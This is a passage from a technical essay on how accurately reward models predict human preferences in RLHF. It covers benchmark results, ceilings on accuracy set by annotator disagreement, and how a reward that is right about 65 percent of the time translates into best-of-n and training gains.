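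This happened in Meta's results, where the safety model was more accurate than the helpfulness model in all four categories, by 13.6 points on the clearest pairs and by less on the others. But its overall accuracy was only 1.3 points higher. If both test sets had contained the same mix of preference strengths, the safety model's average would have been at least 68 percent instead of 64.5. The safety test set must therefore have had a larger share of weak preferences, which hid most of the safety model's advantage.

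Scores vary even more on data from other organizations. The helpfulness model matched 72.0 percent of the choices in helpfulness comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, 75.5 percent in OpenAI's summarization data and 80.0 percent in a Stanford collection of forum answers. Meta trained the model on public comparison data as well as its own, so unfamiliar material does not obviously explain the lower score on Meta's own test set. The answers in that set came from successive versions of one chat model, so they are probably closer in quality than answers from unrelated sources.

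The same problem affects any report of progress over time. As a policy improves, developers collect new comparisons between its better outputs, and the share of close pairs is likely to rise. A reward model's accuracy on the newest data can then stay flat or fall even while its accuracy on equally close pairs improves. Reporting accuracy separately for each strength of preference, as Touvron and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

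### Benchmark scores in 2025 and 2026

Most developers now compare reward models on public benchmarks, where scores are far above 65 percent. By June 2026 the best models had reached 94 percent on RewardBench and 84 percent on its successor, RewardBench 2, according to *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The 84 percent is not a pairwise accuracy, because most items in RewardBench 2 have one good answer and three worse ones. Guessing would score about 25 percent there.

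These scores mainly measure accuracy on pairs with a clear winner. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how RewardBench pairs correct programs with buggy ones and, for requests that a model should refuse, pairs refusals with answers that comply. People checked many of the labels by hand. Viswanathan and colleagues point out that such tests typically assume one response is always better, although RewardBench 2 has a small subset of equally good answers.

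The arithmetic above implies that a benchmark with few close pairs can hardly measure accuracy on them. Suppose 5 percent of a benchmark's pairs are close, and a reward model gets 96 percent of the others right. If it gets 55 percent of the close pairs right, its overall score is about 94 percent. Getting 75 percent of them right would be a very large improvement, but it would raise the overall score by only one point.

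Some newer tests are harder, for different reasons. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model judges an answer by its content rather than its style. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models on both RewardBench and RM-Bench, and every one did worse on RM-Bench. Scores ranged from 78.3 to 90.4 percent on RewardBench and from 52.5 to 76.1 percent on RM-Bench. SteerLM-RM-70B had the lowest RM-Bench score but scored 88.8 percent on RewardBench.

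RM-Bench pairs are hard because an attractive style can distract from a difference in substance. A careful reader could still be quite sure which answer is better, so the pairs are not close in the sense that readers would split over them. Difficulty also varies by subject. The reward model ArmoRM scored 92.4 percent on the benchmark's safety questions and 53.1 percent on its programming questions.

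Frick and colleagues built a benchmark closer to everyday use, called Preference Proxy Evaluations. It contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The votes came from 6,120 people and covered 20 leading models of the time, most of which had already been through RLHF. Frick and colleagues expected this to make the answers harder to rank. They excluded ties when calculating accuracy.

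Three reward models appear in the results of both Chen and colleagues and Frick and colleagues, so each model's results can be compared across the two tests.

| Test set | ArmoRM (8B) | InternLM2 (7B) | Eurus (7B) | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, ordinary chat | 96.9% | 99.2% | 98.0% | – |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 76.8% | 69.5% | 65.6% | – |
| RewardBench, overall | 90.4% | 87.6% | 82.8% | – |
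| RM-Bench, overall | 67.7% | 67.1% | 65.9% | – |
| Arena votes, all | 60.6% | 62.1% | 62.0% | 59.8% |
| Arena votes, similar responses | 60.0% | 60.8% | 62.1% | 61.3% |
| Arena votes, shorter answer won | 56.8% | 45.8% | 39.8% | 6.1% |

All three were nearly perfect on RewardBench's ordinary chat questions but matched only about 60 to 62 percent of real votes. ArmoRM was 7.6 points ahead of Eurus on RewardBench overall but slightly behind it on the votes. The best reward model that Frick and colleagues tested, Athene-RM-70B, matched 66.6 percent of the votes, and a panel of large language models acting as judges matched 68.6 percent. These results are from 2024, and today's models may well do better.

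As with the news summaries, always picking the longer answer was a strong baseline. It matched almost 60 percent of the votes, nearly as many as ArmoRM did. When the shorter answer had won, InternLM2 and Eurus picked it less than half the time, which is worse than chance. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward was the most accurate on these votes, at 62.7 percent, even though it matched only 59.3 percent of all votes.

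Accuracy on the subset of similar responses was almost the same as on all votes. Athene-RM-70B's accuracy fell only from 66.6 to 65.8 percent, and Eurus's did not fall. Each pair of answers in the Arena data has a single vote, so the subset cannot consist of pairs on which users split evenly. As the edited Reddit summaries showed, two texts can resemble each other and still be easy to rank. The result is therefore weak evidence about close pairs and doesn't contradict the steep decline in Meta's data.

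The "hard" version of another benchmark, MRMBench, uses single responses rather than pairs. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on a reward model's internal representation of a response to see whether the representation contained information about six qualities, such as correctness and harmlessness. In the easy version, the classifier chooses between two labels, such as harmful and harmless. The hard version adds an intermediate label, such as "minorly harmful".

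One reward model, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, averaged 79.6 percent on the easy version and 67.0 percent on the hard one. Uniform guessing would score 50 percent on the easy version but only 33 percent on the hard one, which has an extra label. The model therefore beat guessing by slightly more on the hard version, about 34 points compared with 30. The 67 percent is close to some of the pairwise accuracies above, but it measures a choice among three labels instead of two.

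Like OpenAI, Frick and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of answers from the same model, but they used a program to check which answer was correct. They had four language models answer questions in mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming, along with requests with precise instructions. Each model answered every question 32 times. The researchers dropped questions that a model almost always got right or almost always got wrong, then paired correct answers with incorrect ones.

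On these pairs, Athene-RM-70B preferred the correct answer 69 percent of the time on average. Its accuracy was 79 percent in mathematics and 59 percent on graduate-level science questions. ArmoRM averaged 61 percent and InternLM2 60 percent, about the same as on the Arena votes. Picking the longer answer was right only 46 percent of the time. A program decided which answers were correct, so disagreement among people cannot explain these errors.

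## How disagreement among people limits measured accuracy

When people's choices define the correct answer and people disagree, even a perfect reward model gets some pairs wrong, because it can do no better than pick the summary most people prefer. The highest possible accuracy is the majority's average share of the votes across all pairs in the test. Depending on that maximum, a reward model with 62 percent accuracy could be mediocre or close to the best possible.

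### From votes to a ceiling

Let p be the share of people who prefer A. The best guess is the summary that more people prefer, and it matches a random person with probability

max(p, 1 − p)

Two random people agree if both pick A or both pick B, which happens with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

When people split 60–40 over which of two summaries is better, the majority's choice matches a randomly chosen person's label 60 percent of the time, but two randomly chosen people agree only 52 percent of the time. For an 80–20 split, the figures are 80 and 68 percent. Guessing the majority's choice does better because a second person sometimes holds the minority view. The two figures are equal only when people are unanimous or evenly split.

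Researchers rarely know p for each pair, but they can measure the agreement rate a, which is the average of the second formula over all pairs. This confines the ceiling to a range:

a ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The lower limit holds because the best guess does at least as well as a second person on every pair. For the upper limit, let g be the gap between the majority's share and the minority's, which is 0.2 on a 60–40 pair. The best guess is right with probability (1 + g)/2, and two people agree with probability (1 + g²)/2. So the average of g² is 2a − 1. An average of squares is at least the square of the average, so the average gap is at most √(2a − 1).

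The upper limit above restates a 1967 result by Thomas Cover and Peter Hart about the nearest-neighbor rule, which classifies a new item by copying the label of the most similar item it has seen. With enough data, the new item and its nearest neighbor are practically identical, so the rule's error rate approaches the rate at which two labels for the same item disagree. Cover and Hart showed that this rate is at most 2R(1 − R), where R is the lowest error rate that any rule could achieve. *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) gives two short proofs of the inequality that hold for any distribution of the data. Setting R to 1 minus the ceiling gives the upper limit.

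| Agreement rate | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling | Pairs that produce the lowest | Pairs that produce the highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60.4% | 60.4% | 72.8% | 21% unanimous, 79% coin flips | All split 73–27 |
| 65% | 65% | 77.4% | 30% unanimous, 70% coin flips | All split 77–23 |
| 72% | 72% | 83.2% | 44% unanimous, 56% coin flips | All split 83–17 |
| 80% | 80% | 88.7% | 60% unanimous, 40% coin flips | All split 89–11 |

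Labelers agreed with each other 72 percent of the time in OpenAI's training data, but the highest accuracy a reward model could reach depends on how their disagreement is spread across pairs. If everyone agrees on 44 of every 100 pairs and the other 56 are coin flips, a perfect model would be right on all 44 and on half of the 56, for a total of 72 percent. If every pair splits labelers 83–17, a perfect model would score 83 percent. Two labelers would agree about 72 percent of the time in either case, so the agreement rate alone can't show which is closer to the truth. Real data probably lie somewhere between. For instance, if every split from 0–100 to 100–0 were equally common, two people would agree 67 percent of the time and a perfect model would score 75 percent.

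### What 62.3 percent could mean

On pairs of summaries from OpenAI's trained policy, labelers agreed with each other 60.4 percent of the time, so the ceiling is between about 60 and 73 percent. The larger reward model scored 62.3 percent. If a fifth of the pairs had a unanimous favorite and the rest were coin flips, the model had already learned everything there was to learn. (Its score would then be slightly above the ceiling, but by less than the sampling error.)

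If instead every pair split 73–27, the model was ten points below the 73 percent ceiling and picked the more popular summary on 77 percent of pairs. Accuracy against a single person's choice therefore understates how often a model picks the more popular summary, and can do so by a wide margin when votes are close.

The range is wider still because the 60.4 percent figure has a standard error of 5.9 points. The ceiling would be between 54 and 65 percent if the true agreement rate were one standard error lower, and between 66 and 79 percent if it were one standard error higher.

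### Agreement between two people is not the limit

Researchers often treat agreement between two people as the upper limit on a model's performance. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) found this claim in research papers, university lectures and a standard textbook's slides. They also cite an earlier review by Boguslav and Cohen, which found 20 real systems that exceeded that level of agreement.

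To show why, they simulated two annotators who sorted items into two classes. Each annotator chose at random, with a probability that depended on the item through a logistic curve. They then trained a simple model on 500 labels from each annotator. On new items, the annotators scored 0.58 against each other on F1, a common measure of accuracy, and the model scored 0.67 against them. The model did better because it always chose the likelier class, while the annotators sometimes chose the other one. By the formulas above, two such annotators should agree on about 59 percent of items, and the best possible guess should match one of them on about 67 percent. The model had therefore reached the actual limit, which was well above the supposed limit set by agreement between the annotators.

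Richie and colleagues then varied how consistent the annotators were, how far their standards differed, and how much weight they gave to a feature unavailable to the model. The model's performance exceeded the annotators' agreement in 26 of 27 combinations. The exception occurred when the annotators were very consistent, shared the same standard and relied substantially on the hidden feature. The researchers chose these settings, so 26 out of 27 is not an estimate of how often real models exceed agreement. But the exception shows that a model can also fall short of agreement if it lacks information that people use.

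On samples from the smaller supervised model, OpenAI's larger reward model also agreed with labelers slightly more often than they agreed with each other (70.8 versus 68.6 percent), though the difference is within the margin of error. The model may still have had room to improve. At that level of agreement between labelers, a model that always predicted the choice most labelers would make could match individual labelers as much as 80 percent of the time.

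### Assumptions behind the ceiling

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual theory of reward modeling treats each label as a random draw from the whole population's preferences. The range above depends on the same idea, and it holds only if labelers judge each pair independently, the model has no information about who is judging, and the agreement rate and the accuracy figure treat ties the same way.

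Labelers who confer will agree more often, but their choices won't become easier to predict. If every pair were an even split and the second labeler copied the first on a fifth of the pairs, they would agree 60 percent of the time, and the formula would put the ceiling between 60 and 72 percent. The real ceiling would still be 50 percent, because nobody could predict the first labeler's choice better than chance. This could have happened to some extent at OpenAI, where Stiennon and colleagues gave labelers a shared chat room to discuss difficult comparisons. They do not report how often those discussions involved pairs later used to measure agreement, but labelers would have been most likely to discuss close pairs.

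A reward model can exceed the accuracy limit set by labeler disagreement if it is given information about the labeler. In the earlier example, where half the labelers favor short summaries and half favor long ones, a model given the labeler's preference along with the summaries can reach 90 percent accuracy, compared with at most 50 percent for a model given only the summaries.

An even vote isn't enough to determine whether such an improvement is possible. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish lasting differences between people from random variation in each person's answers, or from ties that the labeling form hid. Even a 60–40 vote for A is consistent with 80 percent of people having no preference, if the other 20 percent all prefer A.

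Saravanan and colleagues also show how to measure lasting differences in taste by asking people to judge the same pair twice. Researchers subtract the rate at which people contradict themselves from the rate at which two people disagree. In the example of long and short summaries, people contradict themselves 18 percent of the time and two people disagree 50 percent of the time, and the 32-point gap comes entirely from taste. Letting people decline to choose reveals ties that a forced choice hides. Saravanan and colleagues tested these methods only on simulated data that fit their assumptions, one of which is that a person's second answer is independent of the first. If labelers remember their first answers and repeat them, differences in taste would look larger than they are.

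Careless labeling lowers the maximum accuracy a model can reach when it is scored against those labels. Liu and colleagues model a careless annotator as one who flips a coin. If a fifth of all labels were coin flips, a maximum of 83 percent would fall to about 77 percent. The same model could match careful readers more often, which may partly explain why OpenAI's reward model agreed with researchers more than with labelers.

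Stiennon and colleagues excluded ties from their agreement rates. If one comparison in ten was a tie, counting the ties as coin flips would lower the ceiling on measured accuracy by two or three points. A ceiling based on those rates is therefore too high for a test like Meta's, which included forced choices.

The ceiling on accuracy limits how well a model can predict people's choices, but people can share a bias. If every labeler picked the longer summary regardless of content, agreement and the ceiling would both be 100 percent, and a model that measured only length would reach that ceiling. A milder version of this problem occurred in an earlier summarization project that Stiennon and colleagues built on. Its labelers judged quality differently from its researchers, so the resulting summaries seemed good to the labelers but fairly poor to the researchers. Training labelers better can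 raise agreement and therefore the ceiling, but this helps only if they learn to agree on the right things.

### Estimating the ceiling from several labels per pair

With several labels on each pair, researchers can estimate p directly. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) shows that the average of m labels is an unbiased estimate of the true share, with variance proportional to 1/m. The standard error therefore falls slowly. For an evenly split pair, it is 22 percentage points with five labels and 5 points with 100.

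The ceiling is hard to estimate because it depends on the majority's share, which small samples tend to exaggerate. If five people labeled each pair by flipping a coin, one side would always get at least three votes, and the majority's share would average 69 percent. A researcher who used that average as the ceiling would be too high, because the true ceiling is 50 percent. With three labels per pair the estimate would be 75 percent, and with 100 it would be 54 percent.

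An accuracy ceiling is easy to miscalculate. In *TASTE*, a dataset of graphic designs from May 2026 (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), two groups of five professional designers compared images from four image generators on criteria such as typography and color. The paper reports a "leave-one-out" ceiling of 0.741, which it describes as one designer's accuracy at predicting the majority of the other four. But the formula it used is the majority's share of all five votes, which includes the vote of the designer who is supposed to be left out.

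The designers' vote counts are enough to correct the figure by comparing each designer with the majority of the other four. In a 5–0 vote, all five designers match that majority, and in a 4–1 vote, four do. In a 3–2 vote, the other four are tied 2–2 for each designer in the majority, who gets half a point, and split 3–1 against each designer in the minority, who gets none. The average score on a 3–2 pair is therefore 30 percent instead of 60.

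| Vote | Share of pairs | Score by the published formula | Score with the designer's own vote left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 80% | 80% |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 60% | 30% |
| Average over the designers' pairs | | 74.1% | 60.2% |
| Average if everyone flipped coins | | 68.8% | 50.0% |

Zhu and colleagues also give 0.625 as the average majority share for random voters, but the probabilities in their appendix imply 0.69. Their reported ceiling is therefore 5 points above what random voting would produce, not 12. Their second ceiling, 0.767, assumes that an ideal model gets every 4–1 and 5–0 pair right and half of the 3–2 pairs. But random voters would split 4–1 or 5–0 on 37.5 percent of pairs, and no model could predict which summary would win those votes. The formula would still give random voters a ceiling of 0.69.

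With this correction, their best model looks roughly as good as a single designer. It predicted the panel's majority 61.1 percent of the time, which they describe as about 13 points short of a single designer, but a designer whose own vote doesn't count scores about 60 percent. The comparison is not exact, because the model had to predict a majority of five and the designer a majority of four. The model probably still had a lot to learn, since it got only 65 percent of the unanimous pairs right. If the designers had voted at random, only 6 percent of pairs would have been unanimous, but 17 percent were, so most of the unanimous pairs probably have a real favorite that a better model could identify.

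Stiennon and colleagues left out the labeler's own vote when they compared individual labelers with panels of at least three. On samples from the smaller supervised model, the panel's majority matched the remaining labeler 74.4 percent of the time (± 2.0), while a single other labeler matched 68.6 percent of the time. Because a panel's majority can be used to predict another labeler's choice, the highest possible accuracy must be at least as high as the panel's, apart from sampling error. The reward model's accuracy was lower, at 70.8 percent, which suggests that it had room to improve, although the gap is not much larger than its standard error.

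The panel's advantage is also evidence of how the votes split. If some pairs were unanimous and the rest were coin flips, a panel would predict no better than one person, with 68.6 percent accuracy. If every pair split about 80–20, a panel of three would be right 74.4 percent of the time, which is what the researchers observed. Given the standard errors, the close match is partly luck, and few pairs had enough labels to be included. But it is evidence that the accuracy ceiling on these pairs is nearer the top of its range than the bottom. On the trained policy's samples, the panel's accuracy was 66.0 percent with a standard error of 7.6 points, too imprecise to narrow the range.

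It takes at least four labels per pair to tell whether disagreement is concentrated in some pairs or spread evenly across all of them. If p is the chance that a labeler prefers the first summary in a pair, three labelers all agree with probability 1 − 3p(1 − p). The average of this probability across pairs depends only on how often two labelers agree, so three labels can't distinguish the two cases. With four labels per pair and 72 percent agreement between labelers, a mix of unanimous pairs and coin flips would produce a 2–2 vote on 21 percent of pairs, while pairs that all split 83–17 would do so on only 12 percent. A few hundred pairs with four independent labels each would be enough to detect this difference.

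### Splitting the annotators into two groups

If researchers use the same labels to estimate the ceiling and to score the model, chance patterns in the labels affect both numbers and can make the model look closer to or further from its limit than it is. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) avoids this by dividing each item's annotators into two groups, then using one group's labels to estimate the ceiling and the other's to score the model.

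The main test, from August 2026, used GoEmotions, a collection of texts with emotion labels from about 3.4 people each. A public classifier sorted the texts into seven categories with an error rate of 0.388. Inoshita estimated how much of this error was unavoidable, given the disagreement among labelers. Taking the votes at face value gave an unavoidable error rate of 0.258, while a Bayesian method that corrects for small samples gave 0.391. Trying to remove careless labels before taking the votes at face value gave 0.197.

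With the annotators split into two groups, the most cautious estimate fell to 0.150. Across all the methods, the estimated unavoidable share of the classifier's error ranged from 38 to 103 percent. A share above 100 percent is impossible, and Inoshita treats it as a warning of a problem with the estimate or the test. The only conclusion that every check supported was that at least about a third of the error was unavoidable.

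Labeling emotions is a different task from choosing the better of two summaries, and its seven categories leave more room for disagreement. The uncertainty was smaller but still large on two yes-or-no tasks with about five labels per item. Between 41 and 64 percent of the error was unavoidable when a classifier judged whether a text was offensive, and between 36 and 67 percent when it judged whether a text was ironic.

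Splitting also leaves fewer labels for each estimate. If each pair of summaries has three labels, two go in the first group and one in the second. The two votes in the first group either agree or cancel out, so a guess based on them, with ties broken at random, matches the third person's choice exactly as often as any two people agree. The split removes the circularity but only recovers the agreement rate, and a rate of 60.4 percent is consistent with a ceiling anywhere from 60 to 73 percent.

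## How much a reward that is right 65 percent of the time can improve a policy

A reward model that often picks the wrong summary can still improve a policy a good deal. OpenAI's smaller reward model matched labelers' choices on 65.8 percent of pairs sampled from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model. Stiennon and colleagues used it to train a policy of the same size, and people preferred that policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time. They preferred summaries from a supervised model ten times larger to the human-written ones 43 percent of the time.

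A simple statistical model shows how an unreliable reward can improve a policy, and how much improvement to expect at a given accuracy. It assumes that quality and scores are both normally distributed, which is only roughly true, but its predictions are easy to check against experiments.

### From accuracy to correlation

Suppose a policy writes many summaries of one post, and their true quality and reward model scores are jointly normal with correlation ρ. The scores rank the summaries perfectly if ρ is 1 and are unrelated to quality if ρ is 0.

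Now draw two of the summaries at random. The reward model orders them correctly when the difference in score has the same sign as the difference in quality. These two differences also have correlation ρ, and the chance that their signs match is

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

The formula comes from geometry. Two normal variables with correlation ρ behave like the positions of a random point in a round cloud, measured along two directions separated by an angle of arccos(ρ). Their signs differ only if the point falls in one of two opposite wedges, each with that angle. Together the wedges cover a share arccos(ρ)/π of the circle, so the accuracy is 1 − arccos(ρ)/π.

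Solving the formula for the correlation gives ρ = sin(π × (accuracy − 1/2)). An accuracy of 65 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, 75 percent to 0.71, and 90 percent to 0.95. At 65 percent, the scores account for about a fifth of the variance in quality.

The reward model makes more mistakes when two summaries are closer in quality. With a correlation of 0.45, it is right 53 percent of the time when the summaries differ by a fifth of a standard deviation in quality, 76 percent when they differ by two standard deviations, and 86 percent when they differ by three. Most of its mistakes are therefore on pairs where choosing the worse summary loses little quality.

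### The gain from choosing the best of n

Best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring of n samples, and the highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. A high score partly reflects quality and partly luck, so a summary that scores z standard deviations above average is on average only ρz standard deviations better than average. This gives

gain in quality = ρ × (expected highest of n standard normal draws)

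The expected highest draw is 1.03 for n = 4, 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.51 for n = 100. The table gives the gain in standard deviations of quality, and then how often the chosen summary would be better than another random sample from the same policy.

| Pairwise accuracy | ρ | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.32 (59%) | 0.55 (65%) | 0.77 (71%) |
| 65% | 0.45 | 0.47 (63%) | 0.80 (72%) | 1.14 (80%) |
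| 75% | 0.71 | 0.73 (71%) | 1.25 (83%) | 1.77 (92%) |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.98 (78%) | 1.68 (93%) | 2.38 (98%) |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.03 (80%) | 1.77 (94%) | 2.51 (99%) |

Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 samples with a reward model that is right 65 percent of the time gives summaries that win 72 percent of the time. The win rate can exceed the accuracy because the highest of 16 scores is usually well above a typical one, while the accuracy figure includes many pairs with nearly equal scores.

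Drawing more samples can make up for some lost accuracy, but the number needed rises steeply. At 65 percent accuracy, 100 samples give a slightly smaller gain than 16 samples at 75 percent. With the same reward model, doubling the gain from 16 samples would take around 3,000 samples.

The formula also predicts that best-of-n will achieve a share of the gain available to a perfect judge equal to the correlation ρ. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) provides data to test this. Five language models, acting as judges, scored four answers to each of about 500 prompts. The weakest judge's scores had a correlation of 0.23 with the reference scores, and selecting answers by them achieved 18.6 percent of the possible gain. For the strongest judge, the correlation was 0.70 and the share was 69.4 percent. For all five judges, the share was within six percentage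 points of the correlation.

These are correlations among answers to the same prompt. Correlations across all prompts are higher because some prompts get poor answers from every model, and a judge can notice this without being able to tell which answer is best. In Landesberg's main test of 5,000 prompts, one judge had a correlation of 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within prompts, and it achieved 21 percent of the possible gain.

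That judge also correctly ordered 67.6 percent of the pairs it scored differently, which would imply a correlation of 0.53. But it gave tied scores to about two-thirds of all pairs, and best-of-n has to break those ties at random. The conversion from accuracy to correlation therefore works only if ties are rare or count as half right.

Pairwise accuracy is a good guide to which of several reward models will choose answers best. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) compares 14 scorers, one of which measured only length, on choosing among 32 answers to questions with checkable solutions. The scorers' ranking by pairwise accuracy was close to their ranking by how well they chose, with a median rank correlation of 0.86 across five benchmarks. Ranking them instead by the correlation between their scores and correctness gave a median of 0.64.

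But reward models can be ranked accurately and still perform poorly. In 30 of the 70 combinations of scorer and benchmark, the scorer did worse than a rule that always returned the same numbered sample, such as the seventh. The samples are numbered arbitrarily, so this rule amounts to choosing at random, although the comparison favors it somewhat by using whichever number turned out best.

### Correcting for noisy labels

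Accuracy in the table means agreement with true quality, but OpenAI measured agreement with individual labelers' choices, which include mistakes and personal tastes. The same method can correct for these with one more assumption.

Suppose each labeler forms an impression of each summary, and these impressions have correlation λ with the quality that labelers as a group perceive. If labelers differ from this shared view independently, the impressions of two labelers have correlation λ², and the reward model's scores have correlation ρλ with one labeler's impressions. So

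agreement between two labelers = 1/2 + arcsin(λ²)/π

reward model's match with one labeler = 1/2 + arcsin(ρλ)/π

On the trained policy's samples, labelers agreed with each other 60.4 percent of the time, which makes λ² about 0.32 and λ about 0.57. The larger reward model matched a labeler 62.3 percent of the time, so ρλ is about 0.38. Dividing one by the other gives a ρ of about 0.67. By the labelers' shared standard, the reward model would then pick the better summary about 73 percent of the time. (A perfect reward model would match a single labeler on 69 percent of pairs, which is within the range for the accuracy ceiling found earlier.)

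This estimate is very uncertain because the agreement rate has a standard error of 5.9 points. If the true rate were one standard error higher, ρ would be 0.54 and the accuracy 68 percent. If it were one standard error lower, ρ would be slightly above its maximum of 1, so the data are compatible with a perfect reward model. The error in the 62.3 percent figure adds to the uncertainty.

The data are better for the smaller supervised model, where labelers agreed with each other 68.6 percent of the time and the reward model agreed with them 70.8 percent of the time. In this case, ρ is about 0.82, with a standard error of roughly 0.07, and accuracy against the shared standard is just over 80 percent.

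These samples also provide a check on the assumption of normality. If it holds, the majority of a three-person panel should match another labeler 72 percent of the time. The actual figure for panels of about that size was 74.4 percent, with a standard error of 2.0, so the assumption is at least plausible.

Whether to use the corrected figure depends on who judges the result. If the trained policy wrote 16 summaries and the larger reward model chose one, a ρ of 0.67 implies that the chosen summary would be better than a random sample 82 percent of the time by the shared standard. A single labeler would prefer it only about 69 percent of the time, because that labeler's judgment is noisy. Starting from the uncorrected 62.3 percent gives the same 69 percent, so the correction doesn't predict better results in ordinary human evaluations, which usually count single votes.

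### Why similar samples reduce the gain twice

The gains in the table are in standard deviations of quality among the policy's own samples. If the samples are all about equally good, a standard deviation is a small amount of quality, and choosing among them with even a perfect reward model can't improve quality much.

Similar samples also lower ρ. Suppose a score is the summary's quality plus an error, with standard deviations σ_q and σ_e. Then

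ρ = σ_q / √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

When the samples become more alike, σ_q shrinks, but the reward model's errors need not shrink with it. In Viswanathan and colleagues' analysis of rewards with normally distributed noise, a similar ratio, the gap between good and bad answers divided by the noise, determines the reward model's accuracy.

If quality and error vary equally, ρ is 0.71 and accuracy is 75 percent. Halving the spread of quality lowers ρ to 0.45 and accuracy to 65 percent. On the original scale of quality, the gain from 16 samples falls by more than two-thirds, from 1.25 to 0.39. If accuracy had stayed at 75 percent, the gain would have fallen only by half. Comparing the 65 and 75 percent rows of the table therefore understates how much the gain shrinks when samples are closer in quality, because each row measures the gain relative to the spread of its own samples.

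Reward models trained on close pairs also learn from noisier labels. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) calculates how reliable annotators' choices are when the quality of responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution. The typical gap between two responses is proportional to the spread, so a narrower spread makes correct choices less likely. Annotators pick the better response about 72 percent of the time when the spread is one unit on the Bradley–Terry scale, and about 63 percent when it is half a unit.

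In Landesberg's main test, the four answers came from reasonably good policies. Adding deliberately unhelpful answers raised the same judge's share of the possible gain from 21 to 67 percent, because the judge could easily avoid the bad ones. In a small pilot where all the candidates came from one policy, the judge achieved only 2.2 percent of the possible gain. The pilot used only 24 prompts, so that figure could easily be far off, but a lower share fits the calculation.

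### Results from trained policies

Reinforcement learning changes the policy instead of choosing among its outputs, so the best-of-n formula doesn't apply to it directly. But Stiennon and colleagues found that when the two methods reached the same average reward, people judged their summaries similar in quality, although reinforcement learning had moved the policy further from the supervised model.

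Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well accuracy predicts the results of training in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped. They then used each reward model in turn as the standard for true quality, trained policies with the others, and measured the share of the possible improvement each policy achieved. The correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for reinforcement learning with PPO.

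Policies trained with equally accurate reward models could still differ considerably. Wen and colleagues also derived how accuracy would relate to overoptimization under normal distributions, but their reward models often departed from that relationship. Accuracy alone therefore gives only a rough forecast of how good the resulting policy will be, even in an experiment where another reward model provides error-free labels.

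Frick and colleagues tested nine reward models by using each one to train a copy of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The original model first wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model and prompt, the researchers paired the answer the reward model scored highest with another of the 16, chosen by drawing a rank at random. They trained each copy on one reward model's pairs by direct preference optimization, which needs no further scores during training. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared the trained copies' answers in 12,190 blind votes.

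| Reward model | Arena votes it matched | Arena score after training | Implied win rate over the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 | 55% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 | 54% |
| InternLM2 (7B) | 62.1% | 1204 | 54% |
| ArmoRM (8B) | 60.6% | 1189 | 52% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 | 49% |
| None (original model) | – | 1178 | – |

Each Arena score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the top three reward models clearly improved the policy, but the bottom two may have made no difference. Of the other four reward models, one produced a gain of 22 points and three produced no gain. Among the measures that Frick and colleagues calculated from human votes, accuracy was the best predictor of the final score.

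A reward that is right about 65 percent of the time can therefore improve a modern chat model, but the gains were much smaller than the best-of-16 calculation suggests. For an accuracy of 66.6 percent, the calculation gives a win rate of about 74 percent, while the actual rate was 55 percent. One likely reason is that the votes used to measure accuracy compared different language models, whose answers are easier to tell apart than 16 answers from one model. Another is that the policy learns only part of what it could from the reward model's choices in a round of training. The calculated gain is better treated as an optimistic estimate.

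### Comparing two policies with a reward model

Developers can also use a reward model to decide which of two policies is better. They have both policies summarize the same posts and count how often each one's summary scores higher. Averaging over enough posts cancels much of the noise.

Suppose people would prefer policy A's summaries 55 percent of the time, and the reward model is right about each pair with probability 0.65. The reward model will favor A when A is better and it is right, or when B is better and it is wrong:

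0.55 × 0.65 + 0.45 × 0.35 = 0.515

When verdicts are right 65 percent of the time, a lead of 5 points over an even split shrinks to 1.5. The number of pairs needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of its size, so the developers need about eleven times as many. Putting a 55 percent win rate two standard errors above 50 percent would take around 400 pairs with perfect verdicts and about 4,400 with the reward model's.

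This estimate may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that errors are equally likely on every pair. If they fall mostly on close pairs, as they do under the normal model, the better policy's clearest wins are less likely to be miscounted. A true win rate of 55 percent would then appear as about 52.3 percent, and detecting it would take roughly five times as many pairs as it would with error-free labels.

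Frick and colleagues' data show that averaging can work well. Athene-RM-8B matched only 64.6 percent of individual Arena votes, but when it ranked the 20 language models that wrote the answers, its ranking correlated at 0.91 with the users' ranking. Each model had about 1,600 votes, and some of the models differed more in quality than two versions of one policy usually would.

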